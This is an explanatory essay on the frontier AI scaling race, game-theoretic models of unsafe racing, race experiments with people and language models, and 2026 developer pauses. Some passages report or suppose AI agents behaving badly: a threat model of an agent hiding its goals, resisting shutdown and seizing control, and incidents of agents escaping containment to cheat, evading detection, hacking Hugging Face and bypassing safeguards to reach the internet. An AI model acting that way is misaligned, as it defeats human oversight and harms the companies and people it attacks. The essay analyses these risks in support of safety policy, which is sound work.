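# The frontier scaling race in AI safety strategy, and the case for and against building different systems outside it

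## What the scaling race is and what it means to build outside it

The frontier scaling race is a competition among a few companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Their main method is scaling, which means improving models mainly by adding computing power, data and model size. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The competition is a race because each developer sets its pace partly out of fear that another will overtake it.

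People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about how to respond to the scaling race. Some work at frontier developers or study those developers' models. Others believe that such work contributes to the race, and that safer systems will have to come from people outside it who build on different principles. These critics object to how developers train current systems as much as to how fast they do it, so readers need some understanding of that training to follow the dispute.

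### The frontier recipe

Frontier developers follow roughly the same recipe. They take a transformer, a neural-network architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017, pretrain it on human text, and then train it by reinforcement learning to act as an agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains the training in plain terms in his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

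Pretraining comes first. The network takes a passage of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers repeat this over a large fraction of everything people have ever digitised. The resulting model has encyclopedic knowledge and a strong tendency to imitate. Bengio points out that people wrote the text while pursuing their own goals, and that the patterns the model reproduces carry those goals.

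Reinforcement learning, the second step, is training by trial and error. The model produces an answer or an action, a reward signal scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Trained on problems with checkable answers, the model learns to write out its reasoning, a "chain of thought", before it answers. In agentic training, it learns to complete tasks by using software tools or dealing with people. In alignment training, the reward comes from human raters or from other AI systems that predict what those raters would approve. Pretraining still supplies most of what a model knows, and reinforcement learning refines how the model reasons with that knowledge, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published by the AI publication Transformer.

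The last step is deployment. The developer fixes the model's parameters and gives it tools, permissions and tasks, so that it works as an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and how much it can affect (its "affordances"). In late 2026, a model's degree of agency could be high. Anthropic said that when one of its engineers asked its model Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents over eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*).

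Scaling improves the results of this recipe without requiring a new one. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters; its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion and learned from far more text. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and his colleagues credit a decade of consistent gains to larger networks, larger datasets and more computation when answering. Bengio describes an agent as searching, approximately, for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and a larger model that has trained for longer searches better. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, maintains that scaling language models will never lead to human-level AI, but the publication Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

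Three American companies were clearly at the frontier in late 2026: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates their flagship releases to 9 November for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 10 November for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 November for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Which company led depended on the measure. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Fable 5.2 had passed Carbon to top the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points. The blogger Zvi's *AI #195* put Astra three points behind Fable on that index and level with it on another. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their own benchmark of economically valuable work. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* includes Elon Musk's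 xAI as the fourth contender, and Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba also released new models in November.

### How a capable agent could cause a catastrophe

Better search helps people only if the system searches for the right things. Alignment is the task of making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Misalignment can result from goal misspecification, where developers reward something other than what they want. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, agents earned points for hitting targets along the course, and they drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Misalignment can also result from goal misgeneralization, where the system learns a goal that fits the intended one throughout training and testing and diverges from it only after deployment.

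Such an error could lead to catastrophe through instrumental goals, which are subgoals that help with almost any final goal, such as staying in operation and controlling more resources. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that an agent with a goal of self-preservation has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Its best plan is to behave well and hide the conflict while it is weaker than they are, then act once it is strong enough. By then it might run as many copies of itself as it can find computers for, break into critical infrastructure, sway political leaders, or pay people to do what it cannot do itself. The feared outcome is an irreversible loss of human control and, at the extreme, human extinction. More computing power makes this outcome more likely, since escaping control takes skill at hacking and deception, and also increases the damage that would follow.

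Words like "reason" and "plan" are shorthand here. Bengio explains that a system that has learned by trial and error behaves as if it pursued whatever its training rewarded. The argument doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness, but it holds only if every step does, and nobody knows how likely that is. Bengio and his co-authors argue for precaution because no one has shown the scenarios to be impossible and the possible harm is extreme.

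Events in 2026 made the early steps more credible. Bengio cites agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated on cyberattacks nobody had asked for. These incidents support the claims about wrong goals and concealment much more than the claim about takeover, because cheating on a test is very different from seizing power.

### Four meanings of "outside"

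A group can be outside the race in the architecture it uses, the objective it trains on, the way it assembles a system from parts, or the kind of institution it is. An alternative design is a system that differs from the frontier recipe in any of the first three ways. Some projects are outside the race in one way and inside it in the others.

A new architecture does not by itself take a company out of the race. LeCun's company AMI Labs is developing systems around JEPA, which compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts that summary instead of single words or pixels. But OpenAI is also looking at new architectures for its own models, and recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study them.

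A developer can change a network's training objective, the quantity that training pushes the network to maximise or minimise, while keeping its architecture. The core of Scientist AI, a design from Bengio's organisation LawZero, is a predictor, a system that outputs probabilities of statements and is not trained to influence what happens. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor as a neural network but prescribes no particular architecture, so it could be a transformer. The design changes the objective and the data instead. The objective scores the predictor on a fixed body of data and never on the consequences of its answers. The data record most text as "this person claimed x", whereas ordinary pretraining would supply only x.

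A developer can also keep an ordinary transformer language model and change the system around it. Unreasonable Labs, a startup co-founded by Yuan Cao, formerly of Google DeepMind, combines a language model with a symbolic procedure, a program that manipulates explicit concepts by rules.

Institutions differ in what they answer to. LawZero (2025) chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. It now seems less insulated from governments, since LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, whose ministers praised the project for strengthening their countries' technological sovereignty. The type of institution and the design of its systems can vary independently. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from experience without imitating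 human data at all. This design breaks sharply with the frontier recipe, but the company is a startup that raised over a billion dollars. Conversely, a nonprofit could train an ordinary language model.

These distinctions matter because each kind of departure brings a different benefit. Builders free from commercial pressure might be more careful but still produce a system as dangerous as any other. A company might adopt a safer objective and then race with it.

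### The argument for building outside

The full case for building outside combines a claim about institutions with a claim about design:

1. Competition makes frontier developers less careful.
2. Safety researchers who work with frontier developers speed them up.
3. A system of a different design would be safer.
4. People outside the race can build that system in time, before frontier systems become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.
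5. People would use the new system, and its use would not start another race.

Therefore safety researchers should put their effort into different systems, and should build them outside the race.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If competition did not erode care, a cautious company could do the job from inside. If safety work had no effect on the pace, researchers would lose nothing by staying with frontier developers. A different system would not help if it was no safer or arrived too late. If rivals copied a successful system and competed to make it more powerful, the race would continue with that system. If the five premises were independent and each had a probability of 80 per cent, the chance of all being true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration. A weaker conclusion, that some researchers should work outside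 the race as a hedge, could be justified at a lower probability.

Parts of the argument have unexpected support. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes the line with full agreement but doubts that the industry should police itself. Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that safety staff inside the companies are "in some ways" contributing to a dangerous direction. This is a milder claim than saying that they speed up the race.

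Bengio's other remarks show that the later premises are open to doubt. He now expects trouble sooner than he did, so LawZero has turned to shorter-term goals. A different design could also be less safe. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that language models may be safer than brain-inspired alternatives because they absorb roughly normal human values from the text they imitate. As for use, Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and continually feeding back the results. They would rely on security measures and law, as well as technical safeguards, to prevent this.

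### Three strategies

Stepping outside the race competes with two other strategies. One is to lead the race carefully, as Anthropic says it does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company publishes safety methods that others can adopt and attracts recruits with responsible practices, which competitors then copy to keep up. Amodei admits that the strategy works best from first place, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that such a company draws its rivals into a race toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as one toward better practice, and that it could set the same example from second place.

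The other strategy is to slow the race by agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call for restraint in September 2026, as Business Standard reported in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said the company's own pause in training that month had "a real competitive cost", complained that OpenAI could not tell whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, and proposed shared ones. Amodei wants legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Two members of the United States Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill to ban superintelligence. Product launches did not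 stop immediately after the endorsements, and IBTimes Australia counted several in early October.

People can hold more than one of these positions. Amodei wants to lead and also wants the law to slow everyone down. Bengio builds outside the race and also calls for an urgent halt to the advance in capabilities. In 2025 he and his co-authors wrote that only global coordination can end such a competition. They hoped governments would find it easier to agree on limits once a safer system could deliver many of the benefits of AI.

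## How competition can make every developer less careful

The case for building outside the race begins with the premise that competition makes frontier developers less careful. That would be unsurprising in a company that already cared little about safety, but the premise matters more if it also holds for developers who would all rather be careful. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives conditions under which it does and does not hold.

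### A race between teams that can skip precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later work on AI races still cites, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because nobody uses their AI.

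A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so the larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

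Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams face the same problem, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

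s = μ/(en), with a risk of disaster of 1 − μ/(en),

as long as μ is below en. When μ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety.

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness, but it gains just as much from overtaking the others. Greater enmity between teams makes overtaking more valuable. In this equilibrium, every team would be better off if all of them took more care, but a team that did so alone would only raise its rivals' chances of winning.

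If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones. The risk of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1, and ((en − e + 1)/μ)ⁿ/(n + 1) otherwise.

If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level, s, depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s by more than Δ, so its AI would be safe with a probability of less than s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to it. Overtaking is therefore worse than staying behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader sets s at exactly that limit. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) when μ is larger than e.

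With μ at 1.5, the formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Only its own | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a weak team learns that it can win only by cutting corners, and a leader learns that a rival is close behind. But with low enmity, public knowledge can be slightly safer than private knowledge, as in the last column. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

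In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because teams knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers in late 2026 know far more, at least about their rivals' released models, which independent scorecards rank. The riskier rows of the table therefore now seem to describe the race better.

The formulas do not estimate any real risk. They depend on the rule that every precaution slows development, but the benefits of some precautions may make up for the delay, as Amodei assumes in his "Race to the Top" strategy. The model also has only one winner, and each developer chooses its level of safety once, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and can change course.

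The paper recommends that researchers favour technologies in which taking risks brings little advantage, since nobody can do much about μ in a given technology. The disadvantage of being safe is usually called the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with the less safe one it would replace. A design with a low alignment tax would make even hostile competitors more careful, because they would gain little by abandoning it. This is a reason to look for different systems, though not to keep frontier developers from building them.

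*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed, which agrees with the older model. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help under some conditions.

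### Two developers, two different games

A smaller example shows what it would take for rivals to trust each other. Two developers each choose to work carefully or recklessly. As before, only the winner's choice affects the risk of catastrophe, which is 2 per cent if the winner was careful and 20 per cent if it was reckless. A reckless developer beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time, and two developers who make the same choice have equal chances of winning. Each developer values its own safe win at 100, its rival's safe win at 40, and a catastrophe at 0.

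If both developers are careful, each can expect 0.98 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 68.6. A reckless developer facing a careful rival has a 0.8 × 0.8 chance of winning with a safe system and a 0.2 × 0.98 chance of losing to one, so it can expect 64 + 7.84, or about 71.8. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way, and the last column repeats the calculation with a rival's safe win worth 80 instead of 40.

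| Choices | Rival's safe win worth 40 | Rival's safe win worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 68.6 | 88.2 |
| Reckless, against a careful rival | 71.8 | 79.7 |
| Careful, against a reckless rival | 45.2 | 70.8 |
| Both reckless | 56.0 | 72.0 |

When a rival's safe win is worth 40, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. If its rival is careful, a developer gets 71.8 by being reckless and 68.6 by being careful. If its rival is reckless, it gets 56 by being reckless and 45.2 by being careful. Both therefore choose to be reckless and get 56 each instead of 68.6, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 2 per cent to 20 per cent.

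When a rival's safe win is worth 80, the example becomes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint. A developer now does best by being careful if its rival is careful (88.2 against 79.7), though it still does slightly better by being reckless if its rival is reckless (72 against 70.8). The only change is that the developers mind losing less, which Armstrong and colleagues would describe as a fall in enmity from 0.6 to 0.2.

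The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that a rival is careful would not by itself make a developer careful, because the developer would still earn 3.2 points more by being reckless. An agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to be at least 6.5 points. In the assurance game, reliable evidence of the rival's care is enough, because a developer then wants to be careful too.

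How much trust the assurance game requires depends on how much a developer values a rival's safe win. If it sets that value at 80, it should be careful when it sees more than about a 12 per cent chance that its rival is careful. At 60, it would need to be about 69 per cent sure. Below about 51 the prisoner's dilemma returns, and above 85 care is the best choice whatever the rival does. Small changes in how much developers value each other's safe wins can therefore turn a problem of enforcement into one of trust, or remove it altogether.

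If inspectors reveal how careful a developer is but not how capable its unreleased systems are, verification is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous. However, Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy about capability can make trust harder.

Competition law may also discourage companies from cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists arrangements that would help companies trust one another, such as testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. An antitrust regulator could see a joint pause as an agreement between rivals to restrict output. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies, and recommends legal safe harbours for safety agreements. In 2024,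 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what cooperation is allowed.

### Whether "race" is the right word

All of this assumes that the developers are racing. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warn that talk of a race is a separate danger. Like an actual race, it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict between countries more likely.

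In the assurance game, such talk could start a race even if it was false at first. Suppose that both developers in the example value a rival's safe win at 80 and are being careful. One of them hears repeatedly that its rival will do anything to win. Once it puts the chance that the rival is careful below 12 per cent, its best choice is to be reckless. The rival notices and becomes reckless too.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear that this will happen between the United States and China. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and little of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote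 ÓhÉigeartaigh's recent conclusion that people associated with the United States were almost entirely responsible for creating and promoting the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour racing. China might still start to race if it came to believe that the United States was racing.

Their evidence is about what China says and does in public, so it would not reveal a secret programme. It is also about countries, and a relaxed Chinese government would not stop Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from racing one another. OpenAI complained that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which suggests that "race" describes the companies better than the two states.

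Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, disputes the arms race analogy in her 2023 Time essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She argues that one side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is a losing strategy. She compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone less careful might sprint first.

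Grace lists several facts that would determine which game people are in, including how much slowing down improves safety, how much one side's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster. The worked example shows how sensitive the game is to such facts. With a rival's safe win at 40, raising the risk from reckless work from 20 to 25 per cent lowers the payoff for being reckless against a careful rival from 71.8 to 67.8. This is less than the 68.6 for mutual care, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Even then, care is worthwhile only if a developer is about 92 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too. But the game changes with a rise in risk of only a few percentage points, well within the range over which experts disagree.

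She also points out that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while investors and researchers may care a great deal. For a member of the public who values a safe win by either developer at 100, the race is worth 98 if both developers are careful, 83.6 if one is reckless, and 80 if both are. That person always prefers that each developer be careful, even when both companies have an incentive to be reckless. This gives governments a reason to step in that does not depend on the companies' good will.

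People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that, on these assumptions, a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and the undermining of liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game, and that cooperation is achievable. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

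The risk of war is the least certain of these dangers. Rendall and colleagues agree that states have sometimes attacked a rival that was about to gain a decisive advantage, but give reasons to doubt it would happen here. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it would be extraordinarily dangerous for either to bomb the other's data centres. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the two countries already quarrel over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips.

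The argument about loss of control has a different weakness. States are in an assurance game only if their leaders believe that racing endangers them. A leader who thinks the risk is negligible will race to win, even if that belief is false. Better evidence of danger could therefore change the game, but assurances that a rival is behaving well would not.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue more generally that racing is more dangerous than its supporters suppose, partly because it leaves less time for alignment research, and that it also achieves less. For example, espionage could soon erase the winner's lead and keep it from dominating the loser. They recommend international cooperation, perhaps combined with deterrence. They also wrote the paper with Rendall, so the two works count as one line of argument rather than independent confirmation.

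### When losing seems worse than taking the risk

People who favour racing can accept the mathematics but reject the values that go into it. They claim that some rivals would do terrible things with a safe and obedient superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that such a system could make totalitarian rule permanent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher who disputes the racers' argument, quotes his view that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful".

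*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reports a similar argument about companies from the blogger Scott Alexander. The argument is that if the AI safety community tries to slow AI development, it will mostly slow the United States and discourage the most careful companies, and reckless ones elsewhere will reach advanced AI first. The same reasoning implies that a careful researcher who leaves a frontier developer to work outside the race hands influence to someone less careful.

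Fear of the rival makes restraint harder to arrange. If a rival's safe win is worth 0 in the example, recklessness against a careful rival yields 64 and mutual care yields 49, so a developer gains 15 points by cheating instead of 3.2. But mutual recklessness yields only 40, so even a developer that considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe would prefer an enforceable agreement to a race. It would prefer the race only if the rival's victory were far worse than a catastrophe, with a value below −100, so that losing to the rival would be worse than winning is good. Some officials may come close to that view. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead governments to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

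Aschenbrenner's second argument, which does not depend on hatred of the rival, is that a country well ahead can use part of its lead to improve safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the first part of this argument. When capabilities are public, the leader's level of safety is Δ/e, its lead divided by its enmity toward the rival. A larger lead therefore allows more care, but greater enmity means that the same level of care requires a larger lead. If the leader considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, it will choose complete safety only with a lead of at least 1, which equals the advantage it would gain by dropping every precaution.

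Rendall and colleagues think the rest of the plan is unclear. China would have to stand by while the United States built superintelligence, and would then have to submit to American terms or be overthrown without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want a safety regime, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States. These objections apply to the strategy of using a lead well, but the simpler worry remains that a careless or cruel rival will win if others hold back.

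Grace responds to that worry by arguing that people restrain technologies more often than they think. Geneticists organised a moratorium on early experiments with recombinant DNA. Countries around the world avoid cloning people and editing embryos, though she believes these techniques could make a country more competitive and knows of no explicit agreement between governments. China imprisoned a scientist who used gene editing on babies there. In such cases, people coordinate through stigma, law and a shared sense that the practice is a bad idea, without solving a prisoner's dilemma. Her examples are some evidence against the claim that technology cannot be slowed, but weaker evidence against the fear of an armed rival, because nobody expected that the first country to clone a person would dominate the others.

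### People and language models in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race with controlled payoffs. They paired up volunteers online and asked each to run a company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end received a prize of 100 points, which tied players shared. The winner or tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

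The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict how they played. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns and found that the rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. When a player had been safe in the previous round and the race was level, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant when the analysis accounted for players' first moves (p = 0.048) but not when it left them out (p = 0.113).

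Matching the rival is what the assurance game predicts, and the study gives some support to the idea that one developer's carelessness can spread. But these findings came from searching the data afterwards, so they need a fresh experiment to confirm them. Choosing Unsafe was also not always a mistake, because with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, compared with about 59 for two who always choose Safe. A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the feared AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

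In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and compared them with the human volunteers. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Among seven models from three companies, the figure ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Individual people varied widely in how they played, and each model varied much less. An algorithm that groups similar sequences of play found eleven common patterns and left about 13 per cent of the sequences ungrouped. People showed all eleven patterns, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

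People reacted mainly to the rival's last move, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Telling a model that it was running a company for a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Unsafe play did not rise steadily across races with three, four and five models, but the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so this is not a clean test of the prediction that more teams mean more risk.

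Pham and colleagues doubt that a model's moves always reflect an understanding of the game. They gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and got the expected payoffs right only 17 per cent. In another test, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q changed how a model played, and the result depended on which letter stood for which choice. The researchers call their results exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested. A language model's behaviour in this game is therefore weak evidence of how safe it is elsewhere, and even weaker evidence of what the executives of a frontier developer would do.

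Neither experiment included players without a rival, so the experiments can show how players respond to one another during a race, but not how much less careful the race made them.

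## What frontier developers have done under competition

If the race between frontier developers is a prisoner's dilemma, no developer will slow down alone, but if it is an assurance game, developers will slow down once they can verify that the others are doing so too. A developer might also slow down alone for reasons outside both forecasts, such as when its own carelessness has begun to hurt it or its lead is large enough to allow a delay. There were examples of most of this behaviour in 2026.

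### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to adopt as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

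A company known for its concern about safety made its willingness to stop depend on how close its rivals were. This is the most direct support in the record for the premise that competition makes developers less careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts much the same behavior when everyone's capability is public, with the leader taking only as many precautions as its lead allows.

Anthropic dropped the promise, but Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months. The critical blog post that reports this, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, also describes an Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. A sincere developer in an assurance game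 would make this offer, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it if it expected a rival to refuse, since it would then not expect to have to slow down. The pledge is therefore poor evidence for either game.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

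The signatories included people with real influence over the pace, such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which describes a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. This can affect people's choices in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

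### Pauses after agents broke into other companies

Gao's employer, OpenAI, stopped some of its work within weeks. On 21 July, it announced that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test of their cybersecurity skills, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that it discovered this access only after the attack.

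OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September it paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out fifty days later.

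These pauses count against the forecast that no developer will slow down alone. They don't fit the assurance game either, because OpenAI complains that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. A more likely explanation is that the incidents made carrying on riskier. An agent that breaks into another company can expose its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so the developer has a reason to fix the fault whatever its rivals do.

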